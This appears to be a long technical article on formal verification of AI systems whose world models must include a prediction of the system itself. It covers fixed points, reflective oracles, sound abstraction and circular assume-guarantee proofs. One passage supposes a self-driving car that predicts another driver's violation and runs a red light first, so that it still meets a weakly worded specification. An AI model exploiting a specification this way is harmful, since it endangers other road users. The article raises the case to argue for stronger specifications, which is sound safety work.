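# When a Self-Consistent Model of an AI System Is a Sound Basis for Verifying It

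## Why a verifier may need a model of the system it is verifying

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a stated property. Engineers use it for processor designs and aircraft controllers, where tests can cover only a small share of possible situations. Some researchers now want to extend it to AI systems that act in the world, so that a developer could offer a proof, or a proven bound on the probability of failure, as well as test results. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave these proposals a common form, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes "guaranteed safety by design" among its research directions.

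The proposal has three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect the world. The *safety specification* is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The *verifier* is the procedure that proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Its specification requires it to reject sequences that could go into a pathogen, and its world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. Without the world model, a verifier could prove facts about which sequences the screener accepts, but not about whether anyone would fall ill as a result.

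In the formal version, the *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which the AI system turns its observations into actions. The world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a *credal set*, which is a set of probability distributions over what happens next, used in place of a single distribution. The verifier takes the policy and the world model as separate inputs and computes or estimates how well the policy satisfies the specification in the world model.

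Any guarantee of this kind is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a simple adjustment for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy that the verifier has proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this lower bound is about 37 percent.

Keeping the policy and the world model separate causes no problems in some cases, such as a controller that opens and closes valves in a chemical plant. The chemistry depends on the valve settings, not on what anyone expected the controller to do.

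### How the policy gets into the world model

Many AI systems will act among people and machines that form expectations about them. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of a guaranteed safe system requires the world model to cover all potential future effects of the system that bear on the specification, and some of those effects arise because others act on what they expect the system to do. In arguing that testing has limits, they give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without an accident. That record would stop being good evidence of safety if human drivers, once used to such cars, began to drive more aggressively around them.

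The same case complicates a proof. A driver who expects the car to brake is more likely to cut in front of it. To predict how often drivers cut in, the world model must describe what they expect the car to do, and experienced drivers will expect roughly what it does. The world model therefore has to contain a prediction of the policy that the verifier is checking. This part of the world model is the *self-model*. If the car's planning software also relies on forecasts of how often drivers cut in, the dependence is circular, because the forecast affects the policy, which in turn affects whether the forecast is right.

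A developer can try to avoid modelling the system by predicting less about the people around it. Dalrymple and colleagues propose modelling humans through *nondeterminism*, where the world model lists a set of possible behaviours for each person and the verifier checks the specification against all of them. If the set lets drivers do anything, the verifier needs no model of the car, but it will probably prove very little, since hardly any policy avoids collisions with such drivers. Once the developer narrows the set to what drivers would plausibly do around this particular car, the world model again includes a prediction of the car's behaviour.

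The underlying point predates the proposal. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts "dualistic" agents, which stand outside their environment like a person playing a video game, with "embedded" agents, which are part of the environment they act on. An environment larger than the agent may contain copies of the agent, or trustworthy predictions of it, and then no clean line separates the agent's outputs from the environment's responses.

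An AI system may now realistically encounter copies of itself. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, point out that several AI systems may be instances of one base model, so what one does is evidence about what the others will do. If a verifier is checking one such system in a negotiation where the other parties run on the same base model, the verifier's model of those parties is already largely a model of the system under test. Meulemans and colleagues also point out that, even without copies, other agents predict the system in order to decide what to do, so an accurate model of those agents has to include their beliefs about the system. They call the agent and its environment together the "universe".

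A third reason is that a check on whether an answer is safe to release has to forecast the effects of releasing it, since people read released answers and act on them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a guardrail decides whether to release each of a predictor's answers. The guardrail uses the same predictor to estimate how much releasing the answer would add to the probability of harm, and it withholds the answer if the estimate is above a threshold.

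### A program that does the opposite of what it reads

The difficulty arises in a program of a few lines. The program reads a prediction of its own output, which is either 0 or 1, and then outputs the other number, so no prediction is correct.

More computing power does not help. If a predictor runs the program to see its output, neither can finish, because the program needs the prediction before it can produce that output. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes the same loop in Matching Pennies, a game where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. If each player is a program that has the other's source code and tries to run it, neither finishes. Even a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program will eventually stop, is not enough. It can predict ordinary programs, but in general it cannot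 predict programs that consult the oracle.

The predictor could instead announce a probability p that the program will output 1. Suppose the program outputs 1 if p is below 1/2 and 0 if p is above 1/2. Any p below 1/2 is then wrong because the program is certain to output 1, and any p above 1/2 is wrong because it is certain to output 0. At p = 1/2, the prediction is correct if the program chooses its output by tossing a fair coin, but wrong if it always outputs the same value.

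*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a stylised public-health example of the failure. Policy makers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above one half, and do nothing otherwise. Distancing leads to few cases and no distancing leads to many, so no number between 0 and 1 is a correct forecast. Using probabilities therefore solves the problem only if the behaviour at the threshold is also random.

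Boeken and colleagues propose another remedy, which is to make conditional forecasts, such as "many cases if there is no distancing, few if there is." Publishing both forecasts changes what policy makers do but leaves both true. They show that if we know only which variables influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if the conditions block every path through which the forecast could influence the outcome.

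This matters for verification because the world model of Dalrymple and colleagues already takes the system's action as an input. The verifier can leave out the self-model if predictions of the system affect the outcome only through the system's actions and the policy itself doesn't use such predictions. The valve controller meets both conditions, but the example of the driver who cuts in fails the first, because that driver reacts to an expectation about the car before the car has done anything. The world model could also take the driver's choice as an input, but then it would no longer give the frequency of cutting in, which is needed to bound the probability of collisions. The contrary program is a harder case because its policy is incomplete until someone supplies the prediction, so there is no definite policy to pass to the verifier.

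### What the fixed-point theorems guarantee

The *reaction map* f takes a prediction of the system's behaviour and returns the behaviour that follows when that prediction is used. A *fixed point*, or equilibrium, is a prediction p for which f(p) = p, so it comes true when it is used. For the contrary program, f(p) is 1 when p is below one half and 0 when p is above it.

Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point when the reaction map is continuous, which means that a small enough change in the prediction produces only a small change in behaviour. For a single probability, the proof can be shown by graphing f in a square whose sides run from 0 to 1, along with the diagonal on which f(p) equals p. The graph starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge, because f(0) cannot be less than 0, and ends on or below it at the right edge, because f(1) cannot be more than 1. An unbroken curve between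 these edges has to meet the diagonal, which gives a fixed point. The full theorem covers any continuous map from a closed, bounded and convex set into itself, in any finite number of dimensions. (A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) The probability distributions over a finite list of actions form such a set, so the theorem also applies to systems with many actions.

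Brouwer's theorem does not apply to the contrary program because the program's reaction map jumps at p = 1/2. Kakutani's theorem allows the map to return a set of permitted behaviours for each prediction, provided that every set is non-empty and convex and that the graph contains its own limit points. The program meets these conditions if it may output 1 with any probability from 0 to 1 when p = 1/2. The graph then has a vertical segment that joins its two flat pieces and crosses the diagonal at one half, which gives the program a fixed point there.

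Economists and philosophers argued about this question long before anyone wanted to verify AI systems, as Heitzig (2026) recounts in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern claimed that correct public predictions of social events are impossible because people react to them. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and also Herbert Simon, responded by using Brouwer's theorem to show that if the reaction is continuous, at least one public prediction will remain correct after it is published.

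The theorems guarantee at least one fixed point, but they don't establish how many there are or which one a real system will reach. In an example from Heitzig, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors also read the answer. A confident answer brings in money and effort, and a bleak one drives them away. Heitzig models this with a smooth reaction map that rises steadily from 0.05 to 0.95 and meets the diagonal at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. Each of those three forecasts would be correct if someone announced it. Heitzig observes that a forecaster who picks one is making a decision about the founder's future on grounds that her question didn't supply. According to Heitzig, the design of Bengio and colleagues involves the same choice in the software that decides which predictions to release. They ask that any rule for breaking such ties be written down in advance and open to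 audit.

### Reflective oracles

So far each program has had its own prediction. But a world model may contain many programs that predict one another, and a separate fixed-point argument for every combination would be unwieldy. Fallenstein and colleagues cover all the combinations at once by defining a *reflective oracle*, an idealised predictor that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that may themselves query it.

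A query to the oracle O consists of a program M and a rational number p between 0 and 1. Roughly, it stands for the question "does M output 1 with probability greater than p?", where M itself may call O while it runs. The oracle answers 1 for yes and 0 for no. It is reflective if it meets two conditions for every program that is certain to halt with an output of 0 or 1:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, then O(M, p) = 1 with certainty.
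- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, then O(M, p) = 0 with certainty.

When the probability is exactly p, neither condition applies, and the oracle may answer at random with whatever odds make everything consistent. Separate calls are independent, even when they repeat the same query.

In this notation, the contrary program is M = 1 − O(M, 0.5). Let q be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were greater than 0.5, the first condition would require q = 1, and M would never output 1. If 1 − q were less than 0.5, the second condition would require q = 0, and M would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so 1 − q = 0.5. The oracle therefore answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the program outputs 1 half of the time.

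Fallenstein and colleagues extend Kakutani's argument to prove that a single such oracle exists for all programs. They describe a candidate oracle by two infinite tables. One gives the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query, and the other gives the probability that each program outputs 1. They then define the permissible revisions of these tables. The entry for a query (M, p) must become 1 if the current entry for M is above p and 0 if it is below p, but it can take any value from 0 to 1 if the two are equal. The new entry for a program is calculated from one step of its execution. If that step is a coin flip, for example, the new entry is the average of the current entries for the two programs that the flip could lead to. Because any value is allowed on ties, the permissible revisions always form a convex set. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem then shows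 that some pair of tables is a permissible revision of itself, and such a pair describes a reflective oracle.

The definition also covers programs that might run forever. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) explains that the oracle then behaves as if each program had a definite probability of outputting 1, between the probability that it actually outputs 1 and the probability that it does not output 0. Kusum also notes that some reflective oracles are *limit computable*, meaning that a computer can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to the oracle's answer probabilities. There may be no computable bound on how long that takes, so a working system could at best use an approximation.

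### A program with three correct predictions

The contrary program has a single fixed point, so a verifier that finds a self-consistent prediction for it has found the only one. A small change to the code removes this advantage. Consider the following program M, here called the example program:

1. Query the oracle with (M, 0.3), that is, with the question whether M's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 0.3.
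2. If the answer is yes, output 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1.
3. If the answer is no, output 0.

The idea comes from the discussion under *predictors as agents*, an Alignment Forum post about predictors whose forecasts change what they forecast. One example is an agent that starts a plan only if it is likely enough to carry the plan out.

The oracle answers yes with probability q, and the program outputs 1 with probability x. The program outputs 1 only after a yes, and then with probability 0.9, so x = 0.9q. The oracle's two conditions leave three cases.

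Suppose first that x is greater than 0.3. The oracle must answer yes, so q = 1 and x = 0.9. Since 0.9 is greater than 0.3, this is consistent.

If x is instead less than 0.3, the oracle must answer no, so q = 0 and x = 0, which is also consistent.

Finally, suppose that x is exactly 0.3. The oracle may now answer at random. If it answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 0.9q. This must equal 0.3, as assumed, so q must be 1/3.

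The reaction map shows the same thing. It returns 0 for predictions below 0.3 and 0.9 for predictions above 0.3. At 0.3 it permits anything from 0 to 0.9. Its graph therefore meets the diagonal at three fixed points: 0, 0.3 and 0.9. Unlike in the contrary program, a correct prediction would be possible here even without random answers, because the fixed points at 0 and 0.9 would remain.

All three solutions belong to reflective oracles. The second part of the existence theorem lets us fix the oracle's behaviour on chosen queries and build the rest of the oracle around it. We can set the probability of a yes to (M, 0.3) at 0, 1/3 or 1, and in each case complete the oracle for every other query.

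Now let output 1 be the unsafe action, and let the safety specification be that the probability of output 1 is at most 0.5.

| Probability of output 1 | Probability that the oracle answers yes | Specification (at most 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | holds |
| 0.3 | 1/3 | holds |
| 0.9 | 1 | fails |

A verifier's world model might include the self-model "M outputs 1 with probability 0". The verifier tests the self-model for consistency by applying the reaction map, gets 0 back, and correctly proves from it that the specification holds. A second verifier starts from the self-model "M outputs 1 with probability 0.9", which also passes this test, and finds that the same program violates the same specification. Neither can tell from the program's code which of them is right, because the code is identical in both cases. Only the oracle that the program will consult when it runs differs.

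If the program runs with an oracle of the second kind, the first verifier has certified a system that takes the unsafe action nine times in ten. The discount (1 − ε)ⁿ is little help because it assumes a world model that is rarely wrong at any given step, and this self-model is wrong about the program's behaviour every time the program runs. The first verifier's prediction would have come true if the system had used it. What else would the verifier need to know about the deployed system for its proof to apply?

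## What it means for an assumed self-model to be sound

The first verifier needed to know that the deployed program would do nothing its self-model ruled out. Formal verification makes this requirement precise, because a proof about a physical machine or a large program is usually a proof about a simpler model of it. A model is a *sound abstraction* if it allows everything the real system can do. Anything a verifier proves about all the model's behaviours is then true of the real system too, even if some of those behaviours never occur in the real system.

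### Sound abstractions

Dalrymple and colleagues use the term in a scale of approaches to world models. At level 0 there is no explicit model, and at level 5 the specification has to hold in every possible world. Level 4 consists of models that someone has formally verified to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics. Their definition has these ingredients:

- X is the set of real states, and f is the real dynamics. For each state x, f(x) is a probability distribution over the next state.
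- A is the set of abstract states, which are the states of the model.
- a is the abstraction relation. For each real state x, a(x) is the set of abstract states that describe it.
- g is the dynamics of the model, which does for abstract states what f does for real ones.

The model is a sound abstraction if f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g. The functions apply from left to right, not in the usual right-to-left order, because f cannot take an abstract state as input. On the left side, the real system takes a step (f) and we then describe the result in the model's terms (a). On the right side, we first describe the present state (a) and the model then takes a step (g). The symbol ⪯ means that the right side allows everything that can happen on the left.

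Suppose a pump is either running or stopped. Each hour, a running pump stops with probability 0.1, and a stopped pump stays stopped. An engineer who doesn't know this probability builds a model with two abstract states, R (running) and S (stopped), and lets the pump go from R to S with any probability from 0 to 0.2. For a running pump, taking a real step and then describing the result gives S with probability 0.1. Describing the pump first and then taking a model step gives every distribution in which S has a probability from 0 to 0.2. This set includes the first distribution, so the condition holds for a running pump. It also holds for a stopped pump, since both orders give S with certainty.

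This example stretches the definition slightly. In Dalrymple and colleagues' version, g returns a single distribution, so the engineer would have to get the 0.1 exactly right. Their formal world model instead returns a credal set, which allows some error in that number.

Because the condition holds at every step, it also covers longer runs. In the model, the probability that the pump stops within two hours is at most 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The real probability is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so the bound is correct, though loose. If the engineer had allowed stopping probabilities only up to 0.05, the verifier would have correctly calculated a bound of about 0.10 from the model, but that bound would have been false for the real pump.

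A conclusion carries over to the real system only if it holds for everything the model allows. The engineer's model also allows a stopping probability of 0, but that doesn't mean the real pump might run forever.

Patrick Cousot and Radhia Cousot worked out the same idea for ordinary computer programs in 1977, under the name *abstract interpretation*. An analyser that uses their method runs a program on descriptions of values, such as "x is between 0 and 1", rather than on particular values. Let γ(d) be the set of values that a description d stands for, F one step of the program, and F♯ the analyser's version of that step. The analyser's step is sound if F(γ(d)) ⊆ γ(F♯(d)). This means the new description must cover every result of applying the real step to the values that d stands for.

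Suppose x is between 0 and 1 and the program computes y = x − x. An analyser that tracks only intervals does not record that both terms are the same number, so it computes that y is between −1 and 1. If the specification requires y to be at most 0.5, the analyser reports a possible violation, although y is always 0. *Abstract Interpretation*, an overview of the field, explains why some false alarms of this kind are unavoidable. A tool can always finish and never miss a violation, but undecidability prevents it from also proving every true property. Verification tools are designed to allow false alarms rather than miss violations, because a false alarm wastes the developer's time but a missed violation makes the guarantee worthless.

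Both definitions start from real behaviour that is already fixed. The pump itself determines its dynamics f, while the code and the oracle together determine f for the example program.

Let x be the probability that the deployed program outputs 1, and let the self-model be a set of possible values for x. The self-model is sound if it contains x. The three oracles from the previous section give x = 0, x = 0.3 and x = 0.9, so the self-model {0} is sound only with the first. The interval from 0 to 1 is sound with all three, but no verifier could prove from it that x is at most 0.5. The prediction 0 is self-consistent whichever oracle the program consults, so self-consistency does not guarantee soundness.

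### The argument, premise by premise

A developer who verifies a system against a self-consistent model of it relies on an argument like this:

1. A self-consistent model of the policy exists.
2. The specification holds in the world model with that self-model in place.
3. The deployed policy does only what that self-model allows.
4. So the deployed system meets the specification.

If the rest of the world model is sound, the conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3. Premise 1 is needed only to ensure that the subject of premise 2 exists.

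Fixed-point theorems establish only premise 1, even when they are much more powerful than Brouwer's. Meulemans and colleagues consider an agent whose predictions are a weighted average over a whole class of possible universes, each of them a program that can call an oracle. The oracle has to answer questions about that average, which is itself built from programs that call the oracle. They prove that such an oracle exists and call the resulting predictor a "reflective universal inductor". So even a predictor with an enormous range of hypotheses can have a consistent model of a universe that contains it. But the theorem doesn't concern trained and deployed systems, which may use a different predictor or none.

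Premise 2 is the one that verification tools prove. This may be very hard in practice, but both verifiers in the previous section did it correctly, each for its own self-model.

Only premise 3 mentions the deployed policy, so the information about what was actually built has to come from it. If the oracle answers yes with an unknown probability q, the example program outputs 1 with probability 0.9q, which is within the limit of 0.5 exactly when q is at most 5/9. The missing information is a bound on q, which the code does not provide. A proof that concluded only "safe if q ≤ 5/9" would be correct, and the developer would know to check next whether q meets that condition.

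Premise 3 can also be true at deployment and false a month later. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes an abstraction as a "continuously maintained contract" between a learned world model and the real environment. In its example, a delivery robot trains mostly in the main corridor of a warehouse and then finds a shortcut that appears to offer a high reward. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never encountered the forklifts that drive there. Although the environment hasn't changed, the policy has moved into a region where nobody had tested the abstraction.

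Delgrange proposes that the agent estimate the model's error as it collects data, so that the verifier can mark such routes as uncertified. The proposal is a research agenda without a tested algorithm, and it concerns the agent's model of its surroundings. A self-model is at least as exposed to the problem, because every update to the policy changes what the self-model describes.

### Some fixed point, the actual one, or all of them

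"The specification holds at equilibrium" can mean that it holds at one or more fixed points, at the fixed point the deployed system occupies, or at every fixed point. The example program has fixed points at 0, 0.3 and 0.9, and the three readings can give different results for it. The table shows the results for the original limit of 0.5 on the probability of output 1 and for a looser limit of 0.95.

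| The specification holds at | Limit of 0.5 | Limit of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| some fixed point | true, since it holds at 0 and 0.3 | true |
| the actual fixed point | true if the oracle answers yes with probability 0 or 1/3, false if it always answers yes | true |
| all fixed points | false, since it fails at 0.9 | true |

A developer cares about the actual fixed point, but a verifier that finds one self-consistent prediction and checks the specification there has proved only that the specification holds at some fixed point. The first verifier's mistake is easy to make because every step of the proof is correct, and the error comes only when someone applies the proof to the deployed program.

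Proving the claim for all fixed points avoids the mistake, and with the limit of 0.95 the verifier needs no information about the oracle. But the verifier will reject some safe deployments. With the limit of 0.5, it rejects the example program even when the oracle always answers no. Tools that check a property at every Nash equilibrium of a game have the same trade-off.

Even a proof that covers all fixed points doesn't apply to a system that isn't at one. The contrary program, which does the opposite of the prediction it reads, has its only fixed point at 1/2. Suppose the specification requires the probability of output 1 to be at most 0.6. The program meets this limit at its fixed point. But if it reads an outdated prediction of 0.2, it outputs 1 every time, which breaks the limit.

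If the contrary program always outputs the same value at a prediction of 1/2, it has no fixed point. Every specification, even a contradictory one, then holds vacuously "at all fixed points". The existence theorems do help here, because they rule out this kind of empty proof.

### Circular proofs about two components

Computer scientists met a similar circularity when they tried to verify large systems one component at a time. Few components work properly in every environment, so a proof about one component uses an assumption about the others to establish a guarantee about that component. *Assume-guarantee reasoning* combines such proofs into a proof about the whole system. Abadi and Lamport (1993) explain in *Composing Specifications* that this is subtle because each component has to work properly only when its environment does, and that environment includes all the other components. The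 reasoning is circular if the verifier proves that component C is correct assuming D is, proves that D is correct assuming C is, and concludes that both are correct.

Verification with a self-consistent self-model has the same structure. If the program reads the prediction, it behaves as predicted, which makes the prediction correct.

In *Conjoining Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport (1995) apply the circular rule to two tiny processes. One owns a variable c and repeatedly copies d into it, while the other owns d and repeatedly copies c into it. Both variables start at 0.

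The first example is the claim that both variables, c and d, always equal 0. The first process keeps c at 0 if d is always 0, and the second keeps d at 0 if c is always 0. The circular rule implies that both stay at 0, which is true.

The same rule fails for the claim that both variables eventually equal 1. Each process again meets its guarantee if the other does, since each variable will become 1 if the other does. The rule therefore implies that both variables eventually equal 1, but they stay at 0 forever because nothing ever sets either of them to 1. If both did equal 1, the copying would keep them there, but the processes never reach that state. The same is true of the prediction "M outputs 1 with probability 0.9" when the program's oracle always answers no.

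The rule works in the first case because "always 0" can fail only at a particular moment. The first process to change its variable would do so before the other had broken its promise, which its own promise rules out. Abadi and Lamport call a property that can fail only at some instant a *safety property*. "Eventually 1" is a *liveness property*, which Jonsson and Tsay define in *Assumption/Guarantee Specifications in Linear-Time Temporal Logic* as a property that any finite sequence of states can be continued to satisfy. However long c has been 0, it might become 1 later, so neither process is ever the first to break its promise.

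(Dalrymple and colleagues point out that they use "safety" more broadly than this, for the most important requirements on a system's behaviour. A safety specification in their sense can be a liveness property, such as "after an emergency stop, the ventilator eventually restarts".)

Jayadev Misra and K. Mani Chandy published a repair in 1981. As Jonsson and Tsay describe it, each component must meet its guarantee up to the current step provided that its assumption held up to the *preceding* step. At the first step, then, every component has to meet its guarantee without any help. The rest is induction:

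- At step 0 both guarantees hold.
- If both hold up to step n, then both assumptions hold up to step n, because each component's assumption is the other's guarantee.
- Both guarantees therefore hold up to step n + 1.

The copying processes meet this stronger requirement for "always 0", because the next value of c depends on the current value of d. For "eventually 1", the induction proves nothing useful, because no finite run violates the property. "It has held up to step n" is therefore true of every run, including the one in which both variables stay at 0.

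Real systems contain circles of this kind. *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule* (Rushby, 2001) gives the example of the Time-Triggered Architecture, a design for fault-tolerant real-time systems. Its clock synchronisation depends on knowing which computers currently belong to the group, and group membership depends on synchronised clocks. The dependency is no longer circular once we track time, because synchronisation in round t depends on membership in round t − 1, which depends on synchronisation in round t − 2.

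Some liveness properties can also be proved by induction over time. McMillan (1999), in *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness*, verifies a processor in which instructions wait for one another's results. An instruction eventually finishes if its inputs eventually arrive, and its inputs eventually arrive if the instructions that produce them eventually finish. The producing instruction always enters the processor at least one time unit before the instruction that uses its result. To prove that inputs arrive for an instruction entering at time t, McMillan therefore needs to assume only that instructions entering up to time t − 1 finish. A model checker, a program that checks such claims automatically, completed the proof for any number of registers and execution units in about three seconds.

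McMillan's general condition can be pictured as a graph, with an arrow from each assumption to the statement it helps to prove. An arrow is marked if it uses the assumption only for earlier times. For a finite set of statements, every closed loop of arrows must contain at least one marked arrow. For the copying processes, the marked arrow shows why the proof of "eventually 1" fails. At time 0 there is no earlier time to make assumptions about, so the verifier would have to show without assumptions that one of the variables eventually equals 1, and it can't. Induction over time therefore makes a circular liveness proof sound when the dependence runs back to a starting point that can be proved without assumptions.

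Rushby used a theorem prover to check that McMillan's rule is sound, and the core of the proof is an induction on the time step. But the rule is *incomplete*, meaning it cannot verify some correct systems. Kedar Namjoshi and Richard Trefler, in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (2000), found that several circular rules are also incomplete and constructed one that is both sound and complete. Maier, in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete*, proved that no rule compositional in Maier's sense can be both, so Namjoshi and Trefler's rule must not be compositional in that sense.

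Another of Namjoshi and Trefler's results, that proofs using their circular rules can be converted efficiently into non-circular proofs, matters more for self-models. In these cases, circularity is just a convenient way to organise the proof. But no non-circular proof can derive "M never outputs 1" from the example program's code, because that conclusion is false with one of the oracles.

AI policies are often random, and the induction above doesn't apply directly to a limit on a probability, because such a limit is not a property of any single run. Researchers have extended assume-guarantee rules to cover these limits. *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (2025) generalises earlier rules, including a circular one, to random systems whose exact probabilities are unknown. Its definition requires the assumption and the guarantee to refer to the same values of the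 unknowns and the same way of resolving any open choices. In the example program, this would stop a verifier from assuming an oracle with q = 0 in the proof and then deploying the program with one for which q = 1.

### When a policy predicts its own present action

Many self-predictions involve a delay. Drivers learn what to expect of an autonomous car from how such cars drove last month, and the car's planner today relies on forecasts of those drivers. The car's behavior therefore depends on how such cars behaved earlier, so induction over time can work, provided the property being verified is a safety property in the narrow sense and holds at the start.

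The example program has no such delay. It queries the oracle about the probability of the output it is about to produce, and the oracle's answer depends on that same probability. In McMillan's picture, this is a closed loop without a marked arrow. "The oracle answers no if M never outputs 1" and "M never outputs 1 if the oracle answers no" are both true. A proof rule that allowed the loop would accept this pair as a proof that M never outputs 1. It would also have to accept the matching pair for "yes" and 0.9, and so would prove two incompatible conclusions about one program.

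Some frameworks exclude such loops by construction. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) uses generalised Moore machines. In an ordinary Moore machine, the output depends only on the current state, and the current input can affect only the next state. A guarantee about the current output therefore needs no assumption about the current input. The example program doesn't work this way, because it reads the oracle's answer and acts on it in the same step.

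A developer could add a delay on purpose. Suppose the example program runs in rounds, and in each round it reads its own output probability from the previous round. If the first prediction it reads is 0, a simple induction proves that the program never outputs 1. If the first prediction is 0.9, the same induction proves that the program outputs 1 with probability 0.9 in every round. The starting value now determines whether the program is safe, so the verifier has to know it.

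With the same delay, the contrary program alternates forever. If it first reads 0, it outputs 1, then reads 1 and outputs 0, and so on. Its behaviour is now definite, and the self-consistent prediction of 1/2 is wrong in every round. Adding a delay therefore produces a different system, and a self-model of the original may not describe it.

A policy that can predict also undermines an assumption in the older theory. The specification of a component that relies on its environment can take two forms. The weaker form is an ordinary implication: if the environment always satisfies the assumption made about it, the component always satisfies its guarantee. Abadi and Lamport note that this permits the component to break its guarantee first, as long as the environment breaks the assumption later. The stronger form requires the guarantee to hold for at least one step longer than the assumption.

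*Conjoining Specifications* argues that the weaker and stronger versions of the specification allow the same implementations, because a component could exploit the difference only by predicting that its environment will misbehave, and it cannot predict an environment that it doesn't control. An AI system with a good world model may be able to make such predictions. If a self-driving car correctly predicts that another driver will run a red light, it could run a red light first and still satisfy the weaker specification. The developer of such a system has to ask for the stronger version explicitly.

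Predicting one's own later actions leads to a similar circle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) analyses Self-AIXI, an idealised agent that chooses its actions by consulting a model of its environment and a model of its own policy, rather than by searching through possible futures. Its current action depends on what it expects to do later, and induction from the past doesn't help with this dependence. For environments that also use an oracle, the paper's solution is to have the strategies and the environments share one reflective oracle.

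Developers can also reduce the need to predict simultaneous actions. In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent must meet its own obligation while relying on all the others to meet theirs, which is explicitly circular. The agents coordinate by each having a list of permitted actions, and any combination of permitted actions may occur. If every combination is safe, no agent has to predict which permitted action another will choose. It only has to know that the others will stay within their lists, and a *shield*, a component that blocks forbidden actions, can enforce that.

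When a policy predicts its own present action, then, support for premise 3 has to come from somewhere other than induction over time. There are four ways to supply it:

- The deployed system and the verifier consult the same predictor, so the verifier reasons about the fixed point that the system actually uses.
- The reaction map has only one fixed point, or a known selection rule determines which one the system reaches.
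- The verifier's prediction is only an approximate fixed point, but its residual is small enough to limit how far the real behaviour can be from it.
- The self-model is a set of predictions wide enough to contain the real policy, wherever it ends up.

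## When the system consults the same predictor as the verifier

The fixed-point assumption is best justified when the policy makes its decisions by querying a reflective oracle and the verifier queries the same one. Fallenstein and colleagues describe the simplest such policy, an agent whose whole decision is a single oracle query.

### An agent that decides with one query

The agent chooses between action 0 and action 1. A program W(a) simulates what would happen in the agent's environment if the agent took action a, and a utility function scores each outcome between 0 and 1. The agent should take the action with the higher expected utility. It can't estimate expected utility by running W(0) and W(1) many times, because agents that simulate one another never finish.

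Let U₀ and U₁ be the expected utilities of the two actions. Fallenstein and colleagues define an auxiliary program E that simulates each action once and then tosses a coin weighted by the difference in utility. Overall, E outputs 1 with probability

(U₁ − U₀ + 1) / 2.

The probability that E outputs 1 is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better, and below 1/2 exactly when action 0 is better. The agent uses the query (E, 1/2) to ask the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2, and takes the answer as its action without ever running E.

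Suppose action 0 earns \$20 and action 1 earns \$15, and let utility be dollars divided by 20. Then U₀ = 1 and U₁ = 0.75, so E outputs 1 with probability 0.375. A reflective oracle must answer 0, and the agent takes the \$20.

Their Theorem 3.1 states that the oracle is reflective on the query (E, 1/2) if and only if the agent's action maximises expected utility. The proof consists of writing the two requirements next to each other:

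- A reflective oracle must answer 1 if E outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. A utility-maximising agent must take action 1 if U₁ is greater than U₀.
- A reflective oracle must answer 0 if E outputs 1 with probability below 1/2. A utility-maximising agent must take action 0 if U₁ is less than U₀.

Since the agent's action is the oracle's answer, the two sentences in each pair impose the same requirement. When the utilities are equal, the oracle may answer at random, and either action is optimal. An agent with more than two actions can compare the first two, then compare the winner with the third, and so on.

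The theorem lets a verifier analyse the agent's behaviour by comparing the expected utilities of its actions. If the unsafe action has strictly lower expected utility than the safe one, the agent never takes it. If the two tie, the theorem allows the agent to take the unsafe action with any probability, and only the particular oracle determines that probability. The utilities can also depend on the oracle, because other programs in the environment may consult it too.

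### Several agents and one oracle

Theorem 4.1 extends the result to any number of such agents. Each agent i has its own utility function and auxiliary program Eᵢ, which compares the agent's two actions given how the other agents actually behave. Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i takes action 1. Then these probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on all the queries (Eᵢ, 1/2). In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. The proof applies Theorem 3.1 to each agent.

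Two delivery robots meet in a corridor. Each can keep to its own left (action 0) or its own right (action 1). If they make the same choice, they pass and each gets utility 1. Otherwise, they collide and each gets 0. For the first robot, U₁ is s₂ and U₀ is 1 − s₂, so its auxiliary program outputs 1 with probability (s₂ − (1 − s₂) + 1)/2 = s₂. The first robot therefore keeps right if the second is more likely than not to keep right, and the second robot follows the same rule. There are three equilibria: both robots keep left, both keep right, or both choose at random with equal odds and collide half of the time.

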